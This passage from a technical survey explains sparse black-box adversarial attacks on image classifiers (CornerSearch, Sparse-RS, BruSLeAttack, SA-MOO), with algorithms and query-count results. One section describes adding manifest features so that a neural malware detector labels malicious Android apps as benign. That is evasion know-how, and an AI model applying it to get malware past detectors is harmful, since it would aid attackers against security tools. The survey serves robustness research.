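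The same correction works against CornerSearch on Restricted ImageNet. Croce and Hein attacked a ResNet-50 there, a larger and more recent network than Network-in-Network, using the 89 images out of 100 that it classified correctly. SparseFool broke all 89, changing 143.2 pixels on average, with a median of 101. CornerSearch broke 83, with a mean of 106.7 and a median of 50. Its six failures had a budget of 1,000 pixels each. If we count them at 1,000, the mean rises to 166.9 and SparseFool has the better average. The median hardly moves, so CornerSearch still needed far fewer pixels on a typical image but did worse on the hardest ones. A common budget avoids the problem, and with at most 100 pixels CornerSearch broke 64.0% of the images and SparseFool 49.4%. (PGD₀ always works with a fixed budget, so it has no comparable mean.)

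These counts are upper limits on what an attacker needs, since a better search might succeed with fewer pixels. Zhong and Liu later tested CornerSearch on 15 CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 20 pixels. It reduced the ordinary network's robust accuracy to 1.2%, so it missed very little there. On the 14 networks with some form of adversarial training, robust accuracy after CornerSearch was between 16.5% and 69.9%, and a tuned version of Sparse-RS left it lower on every one. On one of them, it was 43.3% after CornerSearch and 14.9% after Sparse-RS. This fits the worry about additivity, since networks that are harder to fool need larger combinations, but Zhong and Liu didn't test that explanation.

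Croce and Hein also measured how such a small change spreads through a network. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, CornerSearch altered 0.21% of the input values on average. By the last hidden layer, 19.45% of the values were different, and the differences had grown.

### Hiding the changes in texture

The specks that CornerSearch leaves are easy to spot. Limiting every channel to the same small change makes them harder to see, but they still show in smooth areas such as a blue sky. Croce and Hein therefore set a separate limit for each pixel, based on how much the image varies around it.

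For channel j of pixel i, they take the standard deviation of three values: the pixel and its left and right neighbours. They do the same with the neighbours above and below. The sigma map is the square root of the smaller result:

$$\sigma_{ij}=\sqrt{\min\{\sigma^{(x)}_{ij},\,\sigma^{(y)}_{ij}\}}$$

The attacker may then change the pixel to

$$x'_{ij}=(1+\lambda_i\sigma_{ij})\,x_{ij},\qquad -\kappa\le\lambda_i\le\kappa$$

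as long as the result stays between 0 and 1. All three channels share the same λ, so the change mostly makes the pixel lighter or darker and leaves its hue much as it was. The constant κ sets the overall strength.

Suppose a channel has the value 0.5, its left and right neighbours are 0.4 and 0.6, and the ones above and below are 0.3 and 0.7. The standard deviations are about 0.08 and 0.16, and the square root of the smaller is 0.29. With κ = 0.4, the value may change by about 11%, to between 0.44 and 0.56. On a clean vertical edge, the values above and below match the pixel's own, so the smaller standard deviation is zero and the pixel can't change. This is deliberate, because a single odd pixel on a straight edge is easy to see. A channel at zero can't change either, because the formula multiplies the existing value. For greyscale images, Croce and Hein add λσ instead, which lets the attacker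 lighten black pixels.

The hidden version of CornerSearch tests only λ = κ and λ = −κ at each pixel, which makes 2,048 images for a CIFAR-10 input, and then combines the best changes as before. It needs to change many more pixels than the unrestricted attack. In Croce and Hein's two CIFAR-10 examples, the unrestricted attack changed two pixels and one pixel (0.2% and 0.098% of the image), while the hidden version changed about 81 and 34 (7.9% and 3.3%). The evidence that people wouldn't notice the changes consists of example images like these.

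The hidden CornerSearch also fails more often than the unrestricted one. Croce and Hein report success rates of 50 to 70% for hidden attacks on standard models, but in their table this range is for a white-box version built on PGD₀. The hidden CornerSearch left an ordinary MNIST network with a robust accuracy of 80.4% when it could change 50 pixels, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 52.4% when it could change 100. Relative to the networks' accuracy before the attack, these are success rates of about 19% and 41%. The unrestricted CornerSearch fooled the same CIFAR-10 network on nearly every image with only ten pixels.

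The white-box version succeeds more often, partly because it always changes all k pixels. Its changes are also easier to see at the same κ. Croce and Hein think this is because it may make one pixel lighter and its neighbour darker. Lowering κ makes the changes harder to see but reduces the success rate.

Adversarial training on images from the white-box version helped the CIFAR-10 network resist the hidden CornerSearch. Its robust accuracy against the attack was 67.6%, and the attack's success rate fell to about 11%. The network's accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 88.38% to 76.24%.

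## Sparse-RS: random swaps of pixels

Sparse-RS, short for sparse random search, tests a combination of pixels with its first query and then improves it by swapping pixels, whereas CornerSearch tests every pixel alone before any combination. Croce and colleagues released Sparse-RS in 2020 and published it at AAAI, a conference on artificial intelligence, in 2022. The attack is designed to succeed with few queries for a given number of pixels, while LocSearchAdv and CornerSearch are designed to change few pixels, however many queries that takes.

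### The algorithm line by line

Let M be the support, the pixels currently changed. For one image, the attack works like this:

1. Choose k pixels at random as the first M.
2. Give each of them a random corner colour by setting every channel to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Query the classifier and store the loss as L*.
3. If the attack has succeeded or the query budget has run out, stop.
4. Pick a fraction α of the pixels in M at random, and the same number of pixels from outside M.
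5. Build a candidate. The pixels leaving M return to their original colours, the ones entering it get random corner colours, and the rest of M stays as it is.
6. Query the candidate. If its loss is below L*, keep it and update M and L*. Otherwise discard it. Go back to step 3.

Croce and colleagues attack in feature space by treating the colour image as a greyscale image with three times as many pixels and running the same steps.

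In an untargeted attack the loss is the margin, so a negative loss means success. In a targeted attack it is the cross-entropy of the target class t:

$$L(x')=-f_t(x')+\log\sum_{r} e^{f_r(x')}$$

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the model's probability for the target class. At a probability of 0.1%, the loss is 6.9. Once it falls below 0.69, the target has more than half of the probability and must be the top class.

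The target class can also be the most probable with a probability below 50%, and occasionally it becomes the most probable even though the loss rises. Suppose the target has 40% and another class has 45%. In the next candidate, the target drops to 35%, but no other class has more than 30%. The loss has risen from 0.92 to 1.05, so step 6 would discard a successful image. The program that Croce and colleagues released avoids this by also keeping any candidate that is classified as the target.

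Step 5 removes the main weakness of LocSearchAdv, which never restores a pixel. A bad first draw wastes some of Sparse-RS's queries but doesn't use up any of its sparsity budget. However, the search has trouble correcting a colour. If M contains a useful pixel in the wrong colour, the attack has to drop that pixel in a swap that lowers the loss, and later happen to draw it again with a better colour.

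### Every pixel at full strength

Sparse-RS always changes as many pixels as its budget allows, which is meant to flip the label sooner. This also simplifies the search, because the attack needs no rule for when to add or remove a pixel and no penalty in the loss for using too many.

The disadvantage is that the final image may contain changes that don't help the attack or even slightly hinder it. A successful attack that changes 50 pixels therefore doesn't show that all 50 changes were necessary. To find a smaller number, an attacker would have to run the search again with a lower k or prune the result.

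"Full strength" means that every channel is set to one of its limits, but not necessarily the farther one. A nearly black pixel hardly changes if the random colour is black, and a pure black pixel doesn't change at all. On a greyscale digit with a black background, about half of the colours drawn for background pixels have no effect. The released program guards against this only when it swaps a single pixel, so the number of pixels that differ from the original image can be somewhat below k.

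### Fewer swaps as the search goes on

The fraction α shrinks during the search according to a fixed schedule. One setting, α_init, determines all its values, and the first value is already half of α_init. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, Croce and colleagues set α_init to 0.3. With k = 50 and a budget of 10,000 queries, the schedule is as follows:

| Queries | α | αk | Swaps if rounded | Swaps in the program |
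|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 50 | 0.15 | 7.5 | 8 | 7 |
| 50 to 200 | 0.075 | 3.75 | 4 | 3 |
| 200 to 500 | 0.06 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.0375 | 1.875 | 2 | 1 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 0.025 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns differ because the published description rounds αk to the nearest whole number, while the program drops the fraction. The program therefore starts with seven swaps instead of eight and reaches single swaps after 1,000 queries instead of 4,000. An implementation based on the description will search slightly differently from the program.

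Croce and colleagues compare the schedule to the shrinking steps of a gradient method. At the start, most pixels in M are useless, so replacing seven of them loses little and tests seven new ones with a single query. A large swap can also bring in two pixels that help only as a pair. Later, large swaps would almost always remove useful pixels. If 40 of the 50 pixels are useful, a single swap has a 20% chance of removing a useless one, but seven pixels drawn at random are all useless only about once in 832,000 tries.

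The schedule scales with the query budget. With a budget of 1,000 queries, the program reaches single swaps after only 100. A search with a budget of 1,000 therefore differs from the first 1,000 queries of a search with a budget of 10,000, and its success rate may differ too.

### Queries on ImageNet

Croce and colleagues tested the attack against two standard classifiers, VGG-16-BN and ResNet-50, on 500 ImageNet images. They allowed 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. For targeted attacks, they chose each image's target class at random and lowered α_init to 0.1.

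The paper compares Sparse-RS with three other score-based attacks. The ADMM attack, an optimisation method from 2019, first looks for any successful change and then reduces the number of pixels changed. The other two are black-box versions of the gradient attacks PGD₀ and JSMA. They query the model on the image with random noise added and again with the same noise subtracted, then use the difference in loss to estimate the slope in that direction. In the untargeted tests, PGD₀ takes a step after each pair of queries. JSMA averages the estimates from several pairs and then changes the k pixels with the largest estimated gradient.

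The means and medians below count a failed attack as having used the whole budget.

| Setting | Attack | VGG success | VGG mean | VGG median | ResNet success | ResNet mean | ResNet median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, k = 50 | ADMM | 8.3% | 9,402 | 10,000 | 8.8% | 9,232 | 10,000 |
| | JSMA, estimated gradient | 33.5% | 7,157 | 10,000 | 29.0% | 7,509 | 10,000 |
| | PGD₀, estimated gradient | 49.1% | 5,563 | 10,000 | 38.0% | 6,458 | 10,000 |
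| | Sparse-RS | 97.6% | 737 | 88 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| Untargeted, k = 150 | ADMM | 16.9% | 8,480 | 10,000 | 14.2% | 8,699 | 10,000 |
| | JSMA, estimated gradient | 58.8% | 4,692 | 2,460 | 49.4% | 5,617 | 10,000 |
| | PGD₀, estimated gradient | 68.1% | 3,447 | 42 | 59.4% | 4,263 | 240 |
| | Sparse-RS | 100% | 171 | 25 | 100% | 359 | 49 |
| Targeted, k = 150 | JSMA, estimated gradient | 0.0% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.0% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
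| | PGD₀, estimated gradient | 0.4% | 99,890 | 100,000 | 1.4% | 99,357 | 100,000 |
| | Sparse-RS | 98.2% | 9,895 | 4,914 | 95.6% | 14,470 | 6,960 |

Sparse-RS has the highest success rate and the lowest mean and median query counts in every setting. A few hard-to-attack images account for much of its mean. On VGG with k = 50, it failed on nine of 379 images, and these nine contribute 237 of the 737 queries in the mean.

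PGD₀ with estimated gradients usually succeeds quickly or not at all. In their first preprint, Croce and colleagues also gave query counts for successful attacks alone. On VGG with k = 150, the median was six queries for PGD₀ and 25 for Sparse-RS. This comparison favours PGD₀, which broke only 68.1% of the images, presumably the easier ones, but PGD₀ still broke about a third of all the images within six queries. One random direction gives the attacker very little information about 150,528 channel values, so the first steps are probably not much better than strong random changes. Such changes are enough to break a fragile image, but the gradient estimates seem too poor to find the right pixels in a harder one.

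CornerSearch also did worse, despite its much larger query budget. With k = 50, it reached a robust error of 82.0% on VGG and 72.0% on ResNet, compared with 98.2% and 95.8% for Sparse-RS. The CornerSearch figures come from only 100 images because it was too slow to run on all 500.

Targeted attacks needed far more queries than untargeted ones, and Sparse-RS was the only one of these black-box attacks that was effective. CornerSearch succeeded on 3% of images for VGG after more than 450,000 queries, while Sparse-RS reached about 90% on VGG and 80% on ResNet within 20,000. Doubling the sparsity budget to 300 pixels raised the final success rate of Sparse-RS to 99.6% on both networks, but reduced the mean number of queries for VGG only from 9,895 to 7,842.

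### How little searching many images need

A median of 25 queries for VGG with k = 150 means that half of the images fell before the attack had learned much about them. The first query tests 150 random pixels in random colours. At this stage the program swaps 22 pixels at a time, so after 24 more queries it has tried at most

$$150+24\times 22=678$$

different pixels. This is 1.4% of the image, with most of the pixels tested in just one of the eight corner colours. The attack can't have found the best pixels in the image, except by luck. For these images, there must be a great many sets of 150 pixels that work.

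With k = 50, the attack can exchange any of 50 pixels for any of 50,126 others in eight colours, which makes about 20 million possible single swaps from each state. Even a full budget of 10,000 queries covers only 0.05% of them. Random swaps therefore work only if a fair share of the possible swaps lower the loss, which was evidently true for these two classifiers.

The untargeted results at k = 150 therefore reflect how fragile the classifiers are more than how well the attack searches. The targeted attack is a harder test, since random specks are very unlikely to make a network choose one particular class out of a thousand. With the same number of pixels, it needed a median of 4,914 queries on VGG, nearly 200 times as many as the untargeted attack.

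### Expected queries for a linear model

Croce and colleagues also worked out how long the search should take on a simple model. In this model, every input entry is 0 or 1, and flipping entry i changes the margin by a fixed amount wᵢ, regardless of the other flips. The best attack with k flips changes the k entries with the lowest wᵢ. A white-box attacker can get these values directly from the model, while a black-box attacker could flip each of the d entries alone, using d queries, and then pick the best k.

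The search swaps one entry per query. In the analysis, it counts as finished once all k flipped entries are among the m lowest, which is easier than finding the best k.

The chance of a useful swap is the one that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses for helpful pixels, with the m lowest entries as the helpful ones. If i of the k flipped entries are already among them, it is

$$P(i\to i+1)=\frac{k-i}{k}\cdot\frac{m-i}{d-k}$$

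The search always accepts such a swap, because the new entry lowers the margin more than the old one did. It always rejects a swap of a good entry for a bad one, so i never goes down. Adding up the expected waits, starting with no good entries at all, gives Proposition 4.1:

$$\mathbb{E}[t_k]=k(d-k)\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{1}{(k-i)(m-i)}<k(d-k)\,\frac{\ln k+2}{m-k}$$

An ImageNet input has d = 150,528 channel values, and 50 fully recoloured pixels correspond to k = 150 of them. If the chosen entries must lie among the best 10,000, the first useful swap takes about 15 queries on average. The last takes about 2,290, because only one of the 150 entries is still bad and the search picks it to drop only once in 150 tries. The last nine useful swaps account for half of the total queries. This is the same pattern as in the coupon collector's problem, where the last missing card of a set takes the longest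 to find.

The table gives the expected total for several values of m. The last column is for a simpler method that isn't part of the original analysis. It flips random entries one at a time, always starting from the original input, then combines the best k. On average, it needs k(d + 1)/(m + 1) queries to test k of the best m entries.

| Chosen entries must be among the best | Random swaps | Single flips of random entries |
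|---|---|---|
| 150 | 37 million | 149,500 |
| 1,000 | 144,000 | 22,600 |
| 10,000 | 12,800 | 2,260 |
| 50,000 | 2,530 | 450 |

Croce and colleagues conclude that the expected number of queries becomes sublinear when m is large enough compared with k. In these examples, testing every entry takes 150,528 queries, and random swaps take fewer when m is above about 960. They take only 4% fewer at m = 1,000, but more than 90% fewer at m = 10,000. If the attacker must find the exact best 150, random swaps take about 245 times as many queries as testing every entry.

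The expected number of queries grows sublinearly with d only if m also grows. If k and m stay fixed while the input gets larger, the expected number of queries grows in proportion to d. But if, for example, one entry in fifteen is good enough at every image size, the number hardly depends on d.

The last column of the table shows that, on a linear model, testing random entries one at a time takes between a fifth and a seventh as many queries as random swaps for the three larger values of m. Each flip reveals the exact value of one wᵢ, whereas Sparse-RS uses a query only to decide whether to keep a swap and discards the rest of the information. So the theorem shows that random swaps can beat an exhaustive test, but not that they are an efficient way to attack a linear model. Their advantage on real networks must come from something the linear model leaves out.

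Sparse-RS accounts for interactions between pixels because it measures each swap in an image that already contains the other changes. CornerSearch misses these interactions when it tests single-pixel changes on the original image. Croce and colleagues note that most modern networks are piecewise linear, so their analysis of linear models should hold roughly in a small enough neighbourhood of the image. But fully recolouring 50 pixels may well take the image out of that neighbourhood.

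The model also leaves out the choice of colours, and it measures success differently. A real attack stops when the label flips, even if many of its pixels are useless, so it can skip the slowest part of the search. On VGG with k = 50, Sparse-RS needed 737 queries on average, while the formula gives over three times as many even if a third of all entries count as good. The formula helps explain why the last improvements are slow, but it's a poor guide to how many queries an attack on a real classifier will take.

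### Testing the schedule and the luck of the draw

To test whether the shrinking α matters, Croce and colleagues replaced it with constant values on VGG. With small constant values, the attack still broke nearly as many images but needed more queries, especially at k = 150. With the largest values, the success rate fell markedly. At α = 1, the attack replaces all k pixels with a new guess at every query. Its poor results show that keeping good pixels matters, even though many images take very few queries to break.

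With the normal schedule, the success rate stayed close to 100% for values of α_init from 0.01 to 1, dropping slightly for the largest values. The attack used the fewest queries when α_init was between 0.1 and 0.4. At 0.01, it swaps only one pixel at every step. In these tests, the schedule therefore mostly made the attack faster and had little effect on whether it eventually succeeded. All the tests were untargeted attacks on one ordinary network, so they don't settle which values are best for a harder task.

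The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs of the untargeted attack, each with a different random seed.

| Network | k | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 50 | 97.4% ± 0.42 | 745 ± 43 | 86 ± 5 |
| VGG | 100 | 99.8% ± 0.14 | 335 ± 17 | 43 ± 3 |
| VGG | 150 | 100% ± 0 | 193 ± 16 | 26 ± 2 |
| ResNet | 50 | 94.6% ± 0.70 | 1,187 ± 48 | 166 ± 11 |
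| ResNet | 100 | 99.7% ± 0.15 | 571 ± 26 | 74 ± 5 |
| ResNet | 150 | 100% ± 0 | 365 ± 19 | 49 ± 3 |

The differences between runs are much smaller than the gap to the other attacks. The reported mean of 171 queries for VGG at k = 150 came from a run that did slightly better than average, as the mean over ten runs was 193. These deviations reflect only the randomness of the attack. Using a different sample of images would add more variation. For a success rate of 97.6% on 379 images, the standard error from image sampling is about 0.8 points, more than the deviation of 0.42 between seeds.

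### Malware features and square patches

The same search works on inputs that aren't images. Drebin is a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. It describes each app by 545,333 features that are either present or absent. Croce and colleagues trained a small neural network to detect malicious apps, then tried to make it classify them as benign. To keep each app working, the attack could only add features, and only ones from the app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions. This left up to 233,727 features to choose from.

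Added features have no colour, so the attack only chooses which features to add. It starts with much larger swaps than on images, replacing 80% of the added features at once. With k = 80 and k = 160, it reached a very high success rate within 10,000 queries. Its lead over JSMA and PGD₀ with estimated gradients was largest after few queries, probably because the gradient estimates were still too rough to identify useful features. The first preprint had found a similar advantage over JSMA with only 20 to 40 added features. In both cases the attacker needs the detector to return a score, which a real detector may not do.

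Croce and colleagues call the version of the attack for square patches Patch-RS. It has to choose the patch's position as well as its colours. An untargeted attack on a 224 by 224 image uses a patch of 20 by 20 pixels. The patch starts at a random position, filled with randomly coloured squares. About one query in five tests a new position, at first up to 168 pixels away in each direction and later much closer. The other queries recolour a smaller square inside the patch. This step comes from Square Attack, an earlier random search that changes the whole image slightly. The recoloured squares shrink to single pixels, and towards the end the attack changes one colour channel at a time.

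With 10,000 queries, Patch-RS succeeded on 87.8% of images for VGG and 79.5% for ResNet. The white-box attack LOAP, which follows the gradient to recolour the patch and tries small shifts of its position, reached 98.3% and 82.2%. Its success rates fell to 55.1% and 40.6% when it had to estimate gradients from queries. The gap between Patch-RS and white-box LOAP was wider for targeted patches of 40 by 40 pixels. For VGG, Patch-RS succeeded on 72.7% of images with up to 50,000 queries, compared with 99.4% for LOAP.

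A 20 by 20 patch, which contains 400 pixels, fooled VGG less often than 50 scattered pixels did. Placing each pixel separately seems to help the attacker more than changing eight times as many pixels. A fixed shape also makes gradients more useful, because once the patch has a position, a gradient method no longer has to choose which pixels to change.

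## Score-based searches that learn from earlier queries

When Sparse-RS rejects a swap, it keeps no record of which pixels it tried to remove or add, so it may try the same ones again a few queries later. Several later attacks try to learn more from each query or change what they search over.

### BruSLeAttack: one fixed colour for each pixel

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024), in *BruSLeAttack*, designed a search that keeps a record for every pixel of the image. Before the search starts, the attack draws a random picture of the same size in which each pixel has one of the eight corner colours. This is the synthetic image. Whenever the attack changes a pixel, it copies the colour from the same place in the synthetic image. With x for the original, x̃ for the synthetic image and u for a mask that is 1 at the changed pixels and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

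$$x'=u\,\tilde{x}+(1-u)\,x$$

The attack now only has to find the mask. This leaves one-eighth as many choices for each pixel as in Sparse-RS. For a set of k pixels, the number of possible images therefore falls by a factor of 8ᵏ, or about 10⁴⁵ when k = 50. Vo and colleagues describe the search space as eight times smaller, which is true only for a single pixel.

Fixing the colours also makes the record meaningful. If a pixel turned red in one query and white in the next, its usefulness when red would be weak evidence that it would be useful when white.

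The search then runs as follows:

1. Draw ten random masks of k pixels each, query all ten and keep the best.
2. Draw the pixels that will stay in the mask. Those with a higher weight are more likely to stay.
3. Fill the free places with pixels from outside the mask, again favouring higher weights.
4. Query the new mask. Keep it if the loss is lower, and otherwise return to the old one.
5. Update the weights and go back to step 2.

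The loss functions are the ones Sparse-RS uses, and the number of pixels replaced is supposed to shrink over time in a similar way. The published formula for the fraction replaced at query t is

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_0\,(t^{m_1}+m_2^{\,t})$$

with m₁ = 0.24 and m₂ = 0.997. As printed, the fraction grows. For untargeted attacks, where λ₀ is 0.3, it passes 100% after about 40 queries, so the first exponent probably needs a minus sign. With that correction, a targeted ImageNet attack with k = 200 and λ₀ = 0.05 replaces 19 pixels at the first step, two after 1,000 queries and one after 10,000.

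### How a query changes the weights

Each pixel i has two counters. The first, nᵢ, goes up whenever the pixel is in the current mask, the new candidate or both. The second, aᵢ, goes up when a candidate leaves the pixel out and the search rejects that candidate. With the published settings, the weight is

$$w_i=\frac{a_i+0.01}{n_i+0.01}$$

A pixel therefore gains weight when an attempt to remove it fails. (One equation in the paper credits the newly added pixels instead, but the text and the pseudocode both credit the removed ones.)

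The six-pixel toy example shows one update. The attacker may change two pixels and needs B and D to succeed. F and A help less, E has no effect and C makes things worse. Suppose the synthetic image makes every pixel white and the current mask is A and F, with a margin of 3.0. These two pixels start with n = 1. The first candidate replaces F with C, which gives a margin of 5.0, and the search rejects it. The counters then look like this:

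| Pixel | n | a | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.005 |
| F | 2 | 1 | 0.502 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.010 |
| B, D and E | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the next query again replaces one pixel, there is a 99% chance that it keeps F and drops A. C has a 0.3% chance of coming back, while B, D and E have about 33% each. The chance of an improvement is therefore 66%. With a random swap it would be 50%, because C would be as likely to be drawn as any other pixel.

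The same rule can also mislead the search. Suppose the next query brings in B, which cuts the margin to 0.5. The search has not yet tried removing B, so B's weight is only 0.010, and the search will almost certainly try to drop it next. If it replaces B with D, the margin rises to 1.5 and the search goes back to B and F. B now has a high weight, but D, the one pixel that would complete the attack, has a weight of 0.010 because it was in a rejected candidate. D has about a 1% chance of being added next, and E, which is useless, has nearly all the remaining probability.

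In this small example the search would soon run out of untried pixels and return to D, but an ImageNet photograph has enough pixels that it wouldn't run out. The targeted attack described above tries at most about 18,000 of the 50,176 pixels in 10,000 queries, and each untried pixel has about a hundred times the weight of one that it tried once and rejected. Much of what the attack learns is therefore to avoid pixels it has already tried.

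Vo and colleagues call the method Bayesian because they treat the weights as parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities. The term fits loosely, because a Bayesian estimate would normally become more certain as evidence accumulates. Here, a pixel that survived one removal in two queries gets almost the same weight as one that survived 50 in 100.

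### BruSLeAttack against Sparse-RS

On ImageNet, Vo and colleagues compared the two attacks on ResNet-50 and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares). The targeted tests used 200 images with five target classes each, and the untargeted tests used 500 images. The table gives the success rates.

| Goal | Pixels | Queries | ResNet-50, Sparse-RS | ResNet-50, BruSLeAttack | ViT, Sparse-RS | ViT, BruSLeAttack |
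|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 200 (0.4%) | 4,000 | 49.9% | 57.3% | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| | | 10,000 | 79.1% | 82.7% | 45.2% | 49.0% |
| | 500 (1.0%) | 4,000 | 69.3% | 88.6% | 43.1% | 56.8% |
| | | 10,000 | 94.3% | 97.7% | 74.3% | 86.8% |
| Untargeted | 20 (0.04%) | 1,000 | 52.4% | 58.8% | 29.0% | 31.2% |
| | | 5,000 | 66.4% | 72.4% | 46.4% | 46.7% |
| | 100 (0.2%) | 1,000 | 88.6% | 92.2% | 71.2% | 73.0% |
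| | | 5,000 | 95.4% | 98.6% | 92.2% | 92.6% |

BruSLeAttack leads in every comparison, but its margin varies widely. With 500 pixels on ResNet-50, it did nearly as well after 4,000 queries as Sparse-RS did after 8,000 (89.8%). In the untargeted tests on the transformer, the two methods were effectively tied after 5,000 queries, with a difference of one or two images out of 500.

BruSLeAttack's lead over Sparse-RS was smaller on smaller images. In targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with 9,000 pairs of image and target class and a budget of 10 pixels, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 42.3% of pairs after 100 queries and Sparse-RS on 36.2%. After 500 queries, the rates were 68.2% and 66.3%. On STL10, with about 60,000 pairs, 50 pixels and 4,000 queries, they were 94.1% and 91.6%. With samples this large, the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

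The choice of query budget may have helped BruSLeAttack at intermediate query counts. Sparse-RS moves to small swaps sooner when its total budget is smaller, whereas BruSLeAttack's schedule depends only on the number of queries made so far. Vo and colleagues don't state whether they ran Sparse-RS separately for each budget or took the earlier values from a 10,000-query run. If they took them from the 10,000-query run, part of BruSLeAttack's lead at 4,000 queries comes from this difference in schedules.

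The BruSLeAttack paper also tests the attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns scores for only some classes, so it uses the gap between the top label and the target as the loss. With 5,000 queries per image, BruSLeAttack reached its target label on all ten images, in one case after 99 queries. Sparse-RS ran out of queries on five of them according to the detailed results, although the main text counts four. The test shows that BruSLeAttack works on a real service, but ten images are too few to measure how much better it is than Sparse-RS.

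### Testing the parts separately

Fixed colours don't explain the gain. Vo and colleagues gave Sparse-RS the same kind of synthetic image, and it did slightly worse in most tests. With 500 pixels and 4,000 queries, its success rate fell from 69.3% to 67.3%. This makes sense because fixing the colours takes away a choice from Sparse-RS, which keeps no record that consistent colours would make more useful. Letting BruSLeAttack pick from two random colours per pixel on CIFAR-10 lowered its success rate with 10 pixels from 68.2% to 60.1%.

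The attack also uses a dissimilarity map, which contains the difference between the original and synthetic images at each pixel, averaged over the three colour channels. When the attack draws a new pixel, it multiplies each candidate pixel's weight by this difference, so it rarely chooses a dark pixel whose assigned colour is black. The table shows targeted success rates on 500 ImageNet pairs with and without the map.

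| Pixels | Queries | Sparse-RS | BruSLeAttack without map | BruSLeAttack with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,000 | 20.6% | 19.6% | 23.6% |
| | 10,000 | 38.4% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| 200 | 4,000 | 48.4% | 53.4% | 54.2% |
| | 10,000 | 78.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% |
| 300 | 4,000 | 57.6% | 71.6% | 75.6% |
| | 10,000 | 92.0% | 94.6% | 94.6% |

With 100 pixels, the learned weights alone gave no advantage over Sparse-RS, so the map accounts for the whole lead. With 300 pixels and 4,000 queries, the weights account for 14 points of the 18-point lead. Learning from past queries therefore seems to help mainly when the attack changes many pixels.

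The map is computed only from the original and synthetic images, which the attacker has before the first query, so it involves no learning. It steers the attack away from the barely visible colour changes on which Sparse-RS can waste pixels. A version of Sparse-RS that favoured large colour changes might close some of the gap, but Vo and colleagues didn't test one.

BruSLeAttack also gets a better starting point than Sparse-RS because it tries ten masks first instead of a single random draw. The nine extra queries matter little in a run of 10,000 but could matter more in the CIFAR-10 tests with 100 queries, where BruSLeAttack's lead over Sparse-RS was larger than at higher query counts.

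Because the colours are fixed, there may be photographs for which no set of k pixels works with a given synthetic image. Over ten random seeds on CIFAR-10, the overall success rate with 10 pixels stayed between 68.1% and 68.7%, but the attack could have failed on different images each time. An attacker who fails once might therefore benefit from drawing another synthetic image.

BruSLeAttack's lead over Sparse-RS varied with the defence. With 100 pixels and 5,000 queries, an undefended ImageNet network still classified 4.6% of images correctly after Sparse-RS and 1.0% after BruSLeAttack. The gap was smaller on two adversarially trained networks (12.2% against 11.8%, and 68.4% against 66.4%). It was much wider (56.8% against 42.6%) on a network with Random Noise Defense, which adds noise to every image it receives.

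### SA-MOO: shrinking the change after it works

A search can also carry information forward by keeping more than one solution. SA-MOO, the attack in Williams and Li's *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2023), keeps two solutions and exchanges pixels between them. It aims for a low loss, few changed pixels and a small overall change, whereas Sparse-RS minimises only the loss. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) had already treated sparsity and similarity to the original as objectives alongside the probability of the true class.

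For each channel of a chosen pixel, SA-MOO draws +1, −1 or 0. A +1 pushes the channel to its upper limit, a −1 pushes it to its lower limit, and a 0, which has a probability of 30%, leaves it unchanged. All three channels draw 0 with a probability of 2.7%, in which case the pixel keeps its original colour. The size of a change δ is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Because the entries can only be −1, 0 or 1, the squared norm equals the number of changed channels, so reducing the size also tends to reduce the number of changed pixels. Williams and Li therefore drop the pixel count as a separate objective and optimise only the loss and the size.

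With two objectives, the attack needs a rule for deciding which solution is better. Under the usual rule, one solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Consider three solutions for the same image:

| Solution | Margin | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 5 |
| Q | 0.3 | 9 |
| R | −0.1 | 12 |

Only R fools the classifier, but none of the three dominates another in the usual sense, because each improvement in the margin comes with a larger change. The attack could therefore keep P and Q and discard R.

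Williams and Li replace the rule. Solution i dominates solution j in any of these cases:

- i fools the classifier and j doesn't.
- Both fool it, and i has the smaller change.
- Neither fools it, and i has the lower loss.

R now dominates Q, and Q dominates P. The new rule can rank any two solutions that aren't tied. It compares them by loss until the attack succeeds and by size afterwards, so it prioritizes the objectives more than it trades them off. In targeted attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, SA-MOO succeeded 44.2% of the time with the new rule and 8.6% with the usual one.

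In each round, the attack exchanges some pixels between its two solutions, applies random swaps like those of Sparse-RS to both, and keeps the best two of the resulting four. Even after it succeeds, it continues until the query budget runs out, to make the change smaller.

Williams and Li compared SA-MOO with a version of Sparse-RS they changed to use the same dominance rule and to draw zeros as well. They limited attacks to 24 pixels and 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, and to 150 pixels and 5,000 queries on ImageNet.

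| Network | Goal | SA-MOO success | Adapted Sparse-RS success | SA-MOO mean pixels | Adapted Sparse-RS mean pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | Untargeted | 84.4% | 83.5% | 15.0 | 21.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | Targeted | 44.2% | 44.2% | 18.4 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | Untargeted | 98.2% | 97.7% | 113.4 | 135.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 97.6% | 96.9% | 130.6 | 134.4 |

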